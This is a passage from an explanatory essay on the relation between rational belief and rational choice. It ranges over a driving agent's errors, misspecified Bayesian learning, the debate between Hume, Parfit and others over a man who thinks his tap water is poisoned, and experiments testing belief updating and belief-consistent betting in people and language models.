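All these forms of tolerance depend on the task, so a belief that is good enough for one decision may not be good enough for another. The driver's error did not matter when braking cost 1. If another car follows closely, braking might cost her 5, which raises the threshold to 0.5. Her belief of 0.9 still makes her brake, at a cost of 5, when driving on would have an expected cost of 4.

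The Ego whose two errors cancel would also fail at a new task. If a traffic control system asked it for the other car's colour, it would always answer wrongly. If a mechanic repaired its sensor, Ego would see a slow blue car as blue, expect it to be hasty and hit it while turning. Engineers can guard against such changes by using the knowledge base to tie Ego's beliefs more closely to the design-time world than its present goals require. Rakow mentions this option, but it uses some of the resources that the freedom of belief was meant to save, and it helps only with changes the engineers foresaw.

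### Learning with a wrong model

One might expect experience to correct the beliefs that lead to bad choices. But an agent can learn only what its model allows for. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study agents that update by Bayes' rule and always choose what is best by their current beliefs, but whose set of possible models may not include the truth. They show that if such an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles in a state with two properties: the agent's strategy is best given its belief, and its belief is confined to the models that fit best. For a single agent without private signals, the misfit of a model θ is

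K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))]

σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of the consequence y, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability according to the model. Because of the factor σ(x), actions that the agent never takes do not count. What it learns therefore depends on what it does, and the other way round.

Some wrong models do no harm. In one of their examples, a worker chooses how hard to work under a tax whose rate rises with income, but she thinks each extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. To put invented numbers on it, let her income equal her effort x plus a random amount that averages zero. The tax on income z is z²/10, and effort costs her x²/10. Her best effort is where the share of extra income that she keeps equals the cost of extra effort:

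| What she believes about the tax | Condition for her effort | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 − x/5 = x/5 | 2.5 |
| A fixed amount plus a constant rate | 1 − x/5 = x/5 | 2.5 |
| The rate on extra income is the average rate | 1 − x/10 = x/5 | 3.33 |

In the middle row, she fits a straight line to her tax bills. The true schedule is a curve, but the line has the right slope around her usual income, and her choice depends only on that slope. If her circumstances change and she moves to a different income, she will fit a new line to her new bills, with the right slope there. In the bottom row, her model does not distinguish the average rate from the rate on extra income. As a result, she works a third too hard, and seeing more tax bills does not change this.

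A wrong model can also keep an agent from settling on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist with no costs that can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so its average revenue is 68 at the lower price and 20 at the higher. It believes that demand is a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The values that fit actual demand, 42 and 4, are outside these ranges.

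If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This predicts sales of 10 units and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so it should switch to that price. But if it always charges 10, every best-fitting model predicts revenue of more than 50 at a price of 2, so it should switch back. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. It then believes that both prices bring in about 67. It makes the right choice nearly all the time, and its mistakes cost it about 1.3 per period on average.

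In another example, an instructor does much worse. She sees a student perform, praises or criticises him, and sees him perform again. The two performances are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so her feedback has no effect. Insincere feedback reduces her payoff by κ × |s|, where s is the student's first score. She should therefore praise every score above 0 and criticise every score below it.

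If she does this, the students she criticises improve by 0.80 on average and those she praises get worse by 0.80. This is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad performance is likely to be followed by a better one, whatever anyone says. Her model leaves this out. She assumes that a student's second score is the first score plus an effect of her feedback plus random error, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. She then starts to criticise good performances as well.

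How many students she criticises depends on κ, which sets her penalty for insincerity. If κ is about 1.81, she ends up criticising every score below 1, or 84% of scores, and the insincere criticism lowers her payoff by about 0.28 per student on average. As κ approaches zero, she ends up criticising nearly everyone. She updates by Bayes' rule and always chooses the best action given her beliefs, but her best-fitting belief stays the same however many students she sees. If her model also allowed the first score to have less than full weight in predicting the second, she would learn from the students' scores that the first does not help predict the second and that neither praise nor criticism has any effect.

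## Whether an act based on an irrational belief is rational

The instructor who learned to criticise good students acted on a false belief that she had reached by careful updating. It is harder to say whether an act is rational when the belief behind it came from careless thinking. Suppose a man believes that his tap water is poisoned. The water company's tests are clean, his neighbours drink the water without harm, and he has no evidence of poison. He wants safe water, so he walks five kilometres to a shop for a few bottles. By definition, his belief lacks belief rationality and his walk has choice rationality, but philosophers still disagree about whether the walk is rational in the ordinary sense and whether he ought to go.

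### Placing the fault in the belief

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, argued that reason can find fault only with the man's judgement. He held that a passion such as fear does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false and therefore cannot conflict with reason. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on the supposition of something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve his end. The man's fear of poison is of the first kind. Even then, Hume wrote, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". He added that the passion gives way as soon as we see the mistake, so if someone convinces the man that his water is clean, he will no longer want to walk to the shop.

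Hume, however, wrote of false judgements, not badly supported ones. If an unknown leak has poisoned the water, the man's belief is true by luck and passes Hume's test. A neighbour who trusts a good laboratory that has reported poison by mistake would fail it. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) calls this an obvious error, because false beliefs can be rational. Someone with good grounds for thinking a medicine will cure him is not irrational to want it, even if it won't.

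Parfit separates what people have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. If someone falsely believes that their hotel is on fire, it may be rational for them to jump into the canal, though they have no reason to. The man who falsely believes that his water is poisoned has no reason to walk to the shop, but he has what Parfit calls an apparent reason, because his belief would give him a good reason to go if it were true. Parfit holds that a desire is rational if it depends on beliefs that, if true, would give the person reasons to have it, whether or not those beliefs are rational.

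Parfit gives the example of a smoker who thinks that smoking protects his health because a neighbour smoked until the age of 100. Parfit says that this man's desire to smoke is rational, although his belief is not. He compares the man with someone who rationally believes that smoking damages health and wants to smoke for that reason. The second man's desire makes no sense, even though his belief is well supported. Parfit concludes that whether a desire is rational depends on the content of the belief behind it, not on the quality of the evidence for that belief.

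The comparison refutes only the view that a desire is rational whenever the belief behind it is rational. One could still hold that a rational desire needs a belief that has suitable content and is supported by good evidence, and both smokers fail this test.

Parfit also limits his claim to beliefs about ordinary facts. Suppose another man knows that his tap water is harmless but believes that harmless water from a pipe is, in itself, something to avoid. This belief is about what he has reason to want, and it would justify the walk if it were true. But Parfit says that a desire based on such a belief is rational only if the belief is rational too. The reasons for believing that something is worth avoiding are closely connected to the reasons for wanting to avoid it, whereas evidence about whether the water is poisoned is separate from the question of what to do about poison.

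He also reserves "irrational" for clear and serious failures, much as people reserve "wicked" for the worst conduct. If the man knew that a nearer shop sold the same bottles, choosing the distant one might be open to rational criticism without being irrational.

Hume and Parfit therefore agree about the walk, but they disagree about goals. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational even though it rests on no false belief. For Hume, such a preference is not contrary to reason, and he wrote that the same is true of preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

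### Whether the act inherits the fault

A belief can inherit the faults of the belief it rests on. If the man concludes from the supposed poison that his coffee is dangerous too, the conclusion is as badly supported as its premise. The blog post *Inherited Irrationality* (2009) argues, against Parfit, that acts and desires inherit irrationality in the same way.

Part of the argument concerns acts that turn out well by luck. Suppose all the evidence indicates that smoking is harmful, but smoking is actually healthy. A smoker who ignored the evidence then has a real reason to smoke, but smoking still seems foolish of him. The same seems true of the man with the tap water if there turns out to be a leak. We can criticise his walk even though it saved his life, so the criticism cannot be only that he had no reason to go.

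Parfit answers that the man is irrational when he acts, but that the irrationality is in his belief. The post replies that this is too weak, because if the man eats dinner while worrying about his water, he is also irrational when he eats dinner. His belief has nothing to do with the dinner, but it explains the walk, and the post argues that the belief's irrationality therefore carries over to the walk. The post does not claim that the walk makes him more irrational overall, whereas jumping off a roof in response to the supposed poison would be a new mistake.

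The post also proposes that an act is irrational for a person if she rationally ought to believe that it is irrational for her. The man ought to believe that his water is clean and that he has no reason to walk. On Parfit's view, this does not yet show that his walk is irrational, because it can be rational for someone to do what she has no reason to do, as with the jump into the canal. The step from "no reason" to "irrational" requires the assumption that rationality depends on what the evidence supports, which is the point in dispute.

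A follow-up post, *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality* (2009), quotes a later manuscript in which Parfit applies his view to acts as well as desires. Parfit writes that it would be misleading to call the smoker's act practically irrational, since the smoker's only failure is in what he believes. He adds that it would also be misleading to call the act epistemically irrational (irrational as a matter of belief), since smoking is not itself a failure to respond to evidence.

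The follow-up post suggests that two distinctions are involved. The first concerns where a mistake begins. The man with the tap water made his only mistake in forming a belief, while the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays made a mistake about what matters. The second concerns whether beliefs and acts are justified, and one mistake can leave several of them unjustified. On this account, Parfit is right that the man with the tap water made no further mistake when he acted on his belief by going to the shop, and Parfit's critic is right that the evidence does not justify the trip.

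### Demanding evidence, and a search for it

A stricter theory of rationality would require the man's belief to fit his evidence and would also require him to have gathered a sensible amount of evidence. The second requirement is useful because someone can fit his beliefs perfectly to very little evidence. If the man had never read a test result or spoken to a neighbour, a vague worry might be reasonable, but it would still be odd to walk five kilometres every day without finding out more.

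How much evidence it is sensible to gather depends on the downsides of gathering it and on what it could change. In an invented example, the walk makes the man worse off by 10 units, a perfectly reliable home test by 1, and drinking poisoned water by 1,000. If he tests the water, he walks if he finds poison and drinks from the tap if he doesn't.

| Probability of poison | Expected cost of drinking | Of testing first | Of walking | Best choice |
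|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1.001 | 10 | Drink |
| 0.5 | 500 | 6 | 10 | Test |
| 1 | 1,000 | 11 | 10 | Walk |

Testing is best when the probability of poison is between about 0.001 and 0.9. A man who is certain of poison has no reason, by his own beliefs, to spend anything on a test. His bad belief therefore keeps him from running the test that could correct it, and choice rationality alone doesn't require him to check. But if he started out half sure and didn't test, he chose badly by the beliefs he had at the time. We would miss that earlier mistake if we evaluated only today's walk.

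The requirement of sensible investigation has to end at some point, so that the man can act on the evidence he has. He needs beliefs about how reliable the test is and how much is at stake before he can decide whether to buy it, and if he had to investigate those as well, he would never get a drink.

### Acting only on what one knows

In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley propose a stricter condition, that a person may use a statement as a reason for acting only if he knows it is true. The man does not know that his water is poisoned, so he should not use this as a reason to walk. They add that a person may use a statement he knows to be true as a reason whenever the best option if it is true differs from the best option if it is false.

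Hawthorne and Stanley support the principle with examples of ordinary criticism. If Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and leads her friend down the wrong street, the friend can complain that Hannah didn't *know* it was there. In another example, a man owns a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. He reasons that he will lose, that the ticket is therefore worth nothing, and that he should sell it for a cent. His premise is almost certainly true, but the first prize alone makes the ticket worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley say his reasoning is bad because he doesn't know he will lose.

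The case closest to the man with the tap water is that of someone paranoid enough to believe that his hands are dirty just after washing them. He knows he is paranoid in this way, so he disregards the belief. Hawthorne and Stanley think he is right to do so, because he knows that the belief is not knowledge. If he should instead choose by his own beliefs, it is less clear what he should do. One belief supports washing again, and another supports distrusting the first, as if his mind were fragmented.

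An obvious difficulty is that people often have to act without knowing. Schwarz objects that all we can reasonably do is consider the available evidence and choose an option with a good chance of success and few drawbacks. A driver at a fork who thinks a restaurant is probably on the left may rationally turn left. Hawthorne and Stanley agree, but they distinguish what it is rational to do from what one may use as a reason. The driver should not reason from "the restaurant is on the left", but he can reason from "it is more likely to be on the left", if he knows that.

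The likelihoods in Hawthorne and Stanley's reply depend on everything a person knows, not on how confident he feels. The man with the tap water knows about the clean tests and the healthy neighbours, which make poison very unlikely, so he should drink from the tap. This holds even though he does not believe, and so does not know, that the water is safe. Their theory therefore disagrees with Parfit about the walk itself as well as the reason for it.

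A person may have a good reason to act on a belief that falls short of knowledge. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* describes Audrey, who owes a friend ten dollars and pays him with a real note. Neither of them knows that the area is full of counterfeit notes. On the usual view, she does not know that she has repaid the debt, because she could easily have had a fake. But her belief is true and reasonable, and it is hard to see what was wrong with acting on it. The paper concludes that a true and reasonable belief is enough for a good reason to act.

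Hawthorne and Stanley could answer that Audrey broke the rule but has an excellent excuse, which is what they say about people who have every reason to think they know something. The paper gives a case that is harder to answer this way, in which a prison guard has orders to shoot escaping prisoners. One prisoner is escaping, and the guard reasonably believes this, but he does not know it because actors dressed as prisoners are nearby. His orders require him to shoot, but the knowledge principle forbids him to use the one fact that would justify shooting, and having an excuse does not remove this conflict.

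None of this is a defence of the man with the tap water, whose belief is neither true nor reasonable. Both sides of the dispute over knowledge can criticise him, though the dispute does matter for people like Audrey.

### Consistency as a compromise

Under a weaker standard, an act is rational if it is best by the agent's beliefs and those beliefs are coherent. This would exclude people who contradict themselves without requiring anyone to judge the evidence, but coherence is neither sufficient nor clearly necessary for a reasonable belief.

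The man can be perfectly coherent. Suppose he starts with a credence of 0.9 that the company poisons the water and falsifies its tests. In that case a clean report is certain. If the company is honest, he thinks a clean report has a probability of 0.95, because pipes sometimes fail. When a clean report arrives, conditionalization gives

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.905

The report has made him slightly more confident that the water is poisoned. He has broken no rule of probability, and more reports of this kind will only strengthen his belief. A subjective Bayesian has to accept this, as in the case of the two people who drew opposite conclusions from a hundred black ravens.

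Suppose a visitor to a town knows nothing about its water. She would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on the water containing lead, and would also rather bet on heads than on the water *not* containing lead. The first preference requires a probability of lead below 0.5 and the second requires one above 0.5, so no single probability supports both. Yet her attitude is easy to understand, because she has good evidence about the coin and none about the water.

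A defender of coherence would reply that she should treat all these bets as equally good, and that a bookmaker could exploit her. That may show that her preferences are imprudent when bookmakers are around, but it does not show that she has misjudged her evidence. Most of us would say that the visitor thinks more sensibly about water than the man with the conspiracy theory, but the compromise implies the opposite.

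### What the man is required to do

Even if the walk is rational given his belief, it does not follow that the man ought to go. Write B for "he believes his water is poisoned", F for "he fetches bottled water" and O for "reason requires that". Assume throughout that he wants safe water and would rather not walk without need. The requirement that his act should match his belief then has two readings:

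Narrow scope: if B, then O(F)

Wide scope: O(if B, then F)

On the narrow reading, his belief is enough to require him to walk. This seems too easy, since he could then make it true that he ought to do almost anything just by acquiring a silly belief. The wide reading requires only that he not both hold the belief and stay at home. He can satisfy it by fetching the water or by dropping the belief.

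| | Fetches the water | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it is poisoned | Satisfies the requirement | Violates it |
| Does not believe it | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |

Because he can comply in different ways, B and the wide requirement do not together imply O(F). Add that his evidence requires him not to have the belief, and that a person who does not have it should not make a pointless journey:

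O(not B)

O(if not B, then not F)

If reason also requires whatever follows from its requirements, these two lines imply O(not F), so the man ought to stay at home and drink from the tap, even though staying there while keeping his belief would be inconsistent. The wide reading therefore explains how one can say both that the walk fits his belief and that he should not go.

The wide requirement is awkwardly symmetrical, however, because the man can satisfy it by changing either his belief or what he does. Suppose he is tired and decides that his water must be safe after all because he does not feel like walking. He now satisfies the requirement and even has the right belief, but he reached it by wishful thinking, reasoning from what he wants to do to what is true. Walking because of his belief seems a proper way to become consistent, but changing the belief to avoid the walk does not. A defender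 can say that the wishful thinker breaks a different rule, about basing beliefs on evidence, but then the wide requirement captures only part of reasoning well.

A more basic challenge is to explain why anyone has a reason to satisfy such a requirement. The evidence already gives the man a reason to drop his belief, and the facts give him a reason not to walk. If he keeps the belief, acting on it means walking five kilometres for no benefit. Consistency seems redundant if his other reasons already support what it requires, and it is unclear why he should care about it if they don't.

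One answer is that the requirement describes how things look to him. Given what he believes, there seems to be a strong reason to go, and someone who ignored what seemed a strong reason would be recognisably confused. This is close to Parfit's idea of an apparent reason. It explains why the man feels he must go, but it doesn't imply that he has any reason to. Another answer is that matching one's acts to one's beliefs is a good habit, because most people's beliefs about water are sensible. That gives him a reason to have the habit, but not obviously a reason to follow it in this case.

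Timing also matters. If the man cannot give up his belief before he gets thirsty, he can be consistent only by walking. Rakow's Ego is always in this position when it chooses an action, because the belief formation function has already fixed its belief. Rakow's rule for choosing can therefore take the belief as given without implying that the belief was acceptable. The engineers can change the function, so they still have both ways of being consistent.

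### How irrational a believer can be

These views all assume that the man has the belief. Some philosophers argue that we can attribute beliefs to someone only if we take him to be largely rational. If they are right, the rationality of his choices cannot be completely independent of the rationality of his beliefs.

*Belief and Bounded Rationality* (Jago, 2006) discusses Donald Davidson's principle of charity and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as two versions of this idea. Both start from the attitudes an agent ought to have in its circumstances. Dennett treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. He holds that what someone believes is an objective matter, but that one can discover it only by using this method.

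We explain the man's walk by his belief about poison, but the explanation works only if he also thinks that poison is harmful, that the shop sells clean water and that this road leads to the shop. If he believed none of this, the walk would not be evidence that he was worried about poison. He can have one absurd belief because so many of his others are sensible. When we explain his walk, we assume that he has these sensible beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that observers need assumptions of this kind, as well as behaviour, to infer what anyone wants.

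Stephen Stich objected that Dennett's method cannot explain some of the mistakes people make, such as a newspaper vendor giving the wrong change. Dennett replied that if this was a slip, there is no reason to look for beliefs and desires that would make sense of it. Jago accepts that reply for slips but not for mistakes that come from limited time or ability. A chess player may know the rules and see the position, which together determine a winning series of moves, yet run out of time before he finds it. Dennett's method predicts that he will play the winning moves every time. It also predicts that a student who knows the axioms of a theory believes every theorem.

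Dennett suggests starting with perfect rationality and revising downwards, but Jago argues that there is no good general method for doing so. A mathematician may see very difficult consequences in the area she has worked on for months and miss easier ones elsewhere, so no single level of ability fits her. Jago instead treats the consequences of an agent's judgements as an upper limit on what it believes, and the judgements themselves as a lower limit. An interpreter then has to assume that the agent has some ability to reason, but much less than perfect rationality.

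So the interpretation argument limits, but does not eliminate, the split between rational action and rational belief. It rules out a person whose beliefs are all unreasonable and whose acts are still recognisably the best ones by those beliefs, but not the man with the tap water.

It is less clear how the argument applies to a machine with explicit beliefs. An engineer can read the belief stored in Rakow's Ego directly, without inferring it from what the car does, and would know which belief was active even if the belief formation function were random. The argument therefore seems not to apply to identifying the belief. This is an inference from Rakow's definitions, and it assumes that the engineers' labels are correct.

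A stored structure gets its meaning, such as "the other car is slow", partly from its role in choosing, since Ego simulates its actions in the structure and acts on the result. But an interpreter and the engineers could disagree about that meaning when Ego's two errors cancel. Whenever a red, hasty car approaches, this Ego stores "blue" and "hasty", and it turns safely. An interpreter who followed Dennett and did not know the engineers' labels might well decide that the state labelled "blue" means "red", because that makes Ego right about its surroundings. The engineers say that it means "blue" because they defined it that way. If the function were random, the interpreter would find no connection between the stored structures and the road, and could reasonably doubt that they were beliefs about the road. The engineers could still run the model and compute the best actions, but they would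 have no reason to call its inner states beliefs apart from their own decision to do so.

### Disputes about the word and disputes about the act

Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone used different words for different standards. Hubin, for example, writes of "fully subjective" appraisal. Under this standard, it can be rational to try to prove an unprovable theorem. But he assumes that the person has no reason to think the theorem is unprovable, so his example does not settle the case of a man who has plenty of evidence that his water is clean.

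To sort the disputes, suppose the man firmly believes in the poison and walks to the shop in each of four situations:

| His evidence | The water | Hume: is his judgement at fault? | Parfit: is the walk rational? | Does his evidence justify the walk? | Does he know the water is poisoned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against poison | Clean | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Against poison | Poisoned | No | Yes | No | No |
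| For poison | Clean | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| For poison | Poisoned | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |

In the original case, the top row, everyone can agree that the man has no good evidence of poison, that the water is clean and that the walk makes sense given his belief. People who accept all this but still argue about whether the walk is "rational" may only be arguing about a word. *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality* resists this conclusion because Parfit says he uses "irrational" in its ordinary sense, to express the kind of criticism we make when we call something "foolish" or "stupid". People can disagree about whether the walk deserves that criticism, but the answer would not change what the man should do next.

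Other disagreements would affect what he should do. If he weighs his options using his own confidence, he should go to the shop, but if he uses the probability that the evidence supports, he should go to the tap. In the third row, someone who knows that the laboratory made a mistake should tell him to stay at home, while someone with only his evidence should tell him to go. These two advisers need not disagree about rationality, since one has more information than the other.

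The hardest case for advice is a man who will keep believing the water is poisoned whatever anyone tells him. If he stays at home, he may refuse to drink at all. A friend who knows the water is clean could then reasonably tell him to fetch the bottles, without thinking that his belief makes the walk a good idea for anyone else.

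## Evidence on belief failures and choice failures

We cannot tell whether the man with the tap water believes badly or chooses badly just by watching him walk to the shop. An experimenter can also ask him how likely he thinks it is that the water is poisoned. Comparing his answer with the evidence tests his belief rationality, and comparing his choice with his answer tests his choice rationality.

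In a hypothetical experiment, a fair coin selects one of two urns. One contains seven red balls and three blue, and the other three red and seven blue. A volunteer sees a red ball drawn from the selected urn, so the probability that the urn is mostly red is 0.7. He states his own estimate of that probability, then chooses between 6 points for certain and a bet that gives him 10 points if the urn is mostly red. If he cares only about his average points, he should bet when his estimate is above 0.6.

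| Stated probability | Choice | Does the belief fit the evidence? | Does the choice fit the stated belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Bet | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 6 points | No | Yes |
| 0.7 | 6 points | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | Bet | No | No |

The volunteer in the bottom row makes two mistakes but still makes the choice that the evidence supports. He differs from the volunteer in the top row only in his stated probability. The third row can be read another way, because someone who dislikes risk may sensibly prefer 6 certain points to an average of 7. The second comparison therefore depends on an assumption about what people value.

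Outside the laboratory, researchers often have no agreed probability to compare a belief with. They can still check whether someone's answers are consistent with each other, or whether the events he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

The main weakness of the method is that the belief someone reports may not be the one that guides his actions. He may work out a probability only because the experimenter asked for one. The question can also change what he does next. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, had people repeatedly play matching pennies, in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. Asking for beliefs changed how people played, but only in early rounds and only for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs.

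### How far a rational belief should move

Researchers can test how beliefs change without knowing what evidence people received. The test in Augenblick and Rabin (2021), *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, is based on the idea that someone who changes her mind a lot should, on average, also become more certain.

Let p₀, p₁ and so on up to p_T be her successive probabilities for a yes-or-no question. The test uses two quantities:

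Movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

Uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

The uncertainty p(1 − p) is 0.25 when she is undecided and 0 when she is certain. For a Bayesian with a correct view of how evidence arises, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. The proof takes one line of algebra. Over a single step, movement minus reduction is

(2pₜ − 1) × (pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

A Bayesian's next probability must on average equal her current one, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. The second factor therefore averages zero. The first factor is fixed before the new evidence arrives, so the product also averages zero.

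Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps track of the probability that both land heads:

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. No row matches that figure, even though this observer reasons perfectly.

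Suppose someone's probabilities are 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Her movement is 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.44, but her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A Bayesian could produce the same numbers if she received strong evidence that later evidence overturned twice, though this would be rare. A Bayesian at 0.9 can drop to 0.1 with a probability of at most 1/9, since otherwise her average next probability would be below 0.9. The same limit applies to the return to 0.9, and the limit for the first step is 5/9, so the whole sequence has a probability of at most 5/729, or about 0.7%. Among a thousand perfect reasoners, several might therefore have records like this, so picking out one such record afterwards doesn't show that the person isn't Bayesian.

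A single record can count as evidence if the researcher chose it in advance and the movement is extreme enough. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin point out that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 5, since a higher chance would push her average movement above 0.25. A more complicated proof lowers this cutoff to 2.07, and simulations suggest the true cutoff is about 1.31. A movement of 1.44 is therefore suspicious but below the proven cutoff.

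With many records, lucky and unlucky sequences of evidence tend to cancel out. If a hundred people had an average movement of 1.44 and an average reduction of 0.16, chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test based on averages only when the total movement in the data is at least 3.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who revised their beliefs a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit. On the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, price movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

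Beliefs can move too much because people overreact to new evidence or forget what earlier evidence showed. They can move too little because people underreact or cling to a first impression. The same people may make opposite errors in different situations. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. In a mixed set of records, these errors could partly offset each other.

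The test also misses some plain violations. Someone who always moves from 0.5 to 0.75 has a movement of 0.0625 and a reduction of 0.0625, so she passes, although a Bayesian could not know in advance which way her belief would move. Large random errors in reported beliefs can also make the test find violations that aren't there, because they add movement that people's actual beliefs may not contain. For example, a forecaster who thinks 0.7 throughout but alternates between reporting 0.6 and 0.8 seems to keep changing her mind.

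### People who do not follow their stated beliefs

The second comparison, between belief and choice, is easiest in games with known payoffs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-person games with three actions for each player. The players also stated how likely they thought each of their opponent's actions was. In almost half of the games, they failed to choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs. Random choices would fail in two thirds of the games, so the players' beliefs and choices were connected, but only loosely.

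An invented game shows what such a failure can mean. The first three columns of numbers are a player's payoffs, and the last three are her expected payoffs under different beliefs about Left, Centre and Right.

| Her action | Left | Centre | Right | Belief 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Belief 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 | All equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 60 | 20 | 10 | 38 | 36 | 30 |
| Middle | 30 | 50 | 30 | 36 | 37 | 36.7 |
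| Bottom | 10 | 30 | 60 | 26 | 27 | 33.3 |

Suppose she states the first belief but plays Middle. The experimenter counts this as a failure, since Top is better by 2. But if she actually held the second belief and reported it slightly wrongly, Middle was the right choice. Counting failures also treats Middle and Bottom as equally bad, although Bottom would have been much worse given her stated belief.

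Reporting errors do not seem to explain everything. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also fitted a statistical model to the choices and stated beliefs together, allowing for noise in both, and still rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs lay behind them. Asking for beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later choices, so the disturbance that Rutstrom and Wilcox found is not an obvious explanation either.

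Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people see the game differently when they state beliefs than when they play. People seemed to pay more attention to what the opponent wanted when they stated beliefs. In the invented game, a player who ignores her opponent's payoffs while choosing might treat his three actions as equally likely, which makes Middle her best choice. When the experimenter then asks her to predict his action, she studies his payoffs and arrives at the first belief.

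It is unclear whether this player failed at choosing or at forming beliefs. She chose badly given her stated belief, but well given the cruder belief she was using at the time. If we judge her by the cruder belief, her mistake was to ignore evidence she had about her opponent. The experiment shows that people's choices do not match their stated beliefs, but not that they choose badly given the beliefs they act on.

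### Belief and action in language models

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Researchers can ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so the first answer cannot influence the second. They can also repeat either question hundreds of times.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested belief updating and betting separately in seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. Newer models have superseded all of them.

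The researchers tested updating with 767 medical records of patients with and without diabetes. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements and asked for the probability of diabetes, then gave it the rest and asked again. They also asked the model how likely the additional measurements were with and without diabetes, and used its answers and Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been.

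The average squared gap between the calculated and the actual answer was 0.06 for Llama, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of about 0.24 for Llama and 0.5 for the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every model except GPT-4o, the probability after all the measurements also predicted the diagnosis less well than the probability before them, so these models' updated probabilities fit the evidence poorly as well as being inconsistent. The gap alone does not show which answer is wrong, because a model could respond sensibly to the new measurements but estimate poorly how likely they were.

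For the test of choice, Pal and colleagues took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model first gave its probability for an event. The researchers then told it the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100. In one version, the model's goal was to maximise the expected logarithm of its money. With a belief p and a market probability m below p, it should then bet this share of its money on "yes":

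(p − m) / (1 − m)

With p = 0.35 and m = 0.25, for example, the right bet is $13.30. In this version, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been, and many models chose the wrong side. Each model bet on the side its stated belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their stated beliefs.

Difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount when the bet was on a fair coin. A shift in their estimates toward the market probability does not explain it either. A model that estimated 0.7 and saw a market probability of 0.45 might reasonably lower its estimate to 0.55, but it should still bet on "yes".

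The models may have acted on a belief they formed while working out the bet. Their betting directions under two different goals had correlations of about 0.85 to 0.9, so something steady seems to have guided the bets, but the stated probabilities did not capture it.

Across the seven models, consistent updating correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on the diabetes task. Betting in line with stated beliefs correlated less strongly with forecasting accuracy, at 0.11 to 0.64. Seven models are too few for precise figures, but the contrast fits the idea that consistent updating and betting in line with beliefs are separate standards.

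Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided having to assume what a model values. They asked for probabilities and diagnoses in four medical tasks, using GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The model could diagnose a condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability is the belief behind these decisions, two things should be true:

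- The decision should contain no information about the patient's condition beyond what the stated probability already contains.
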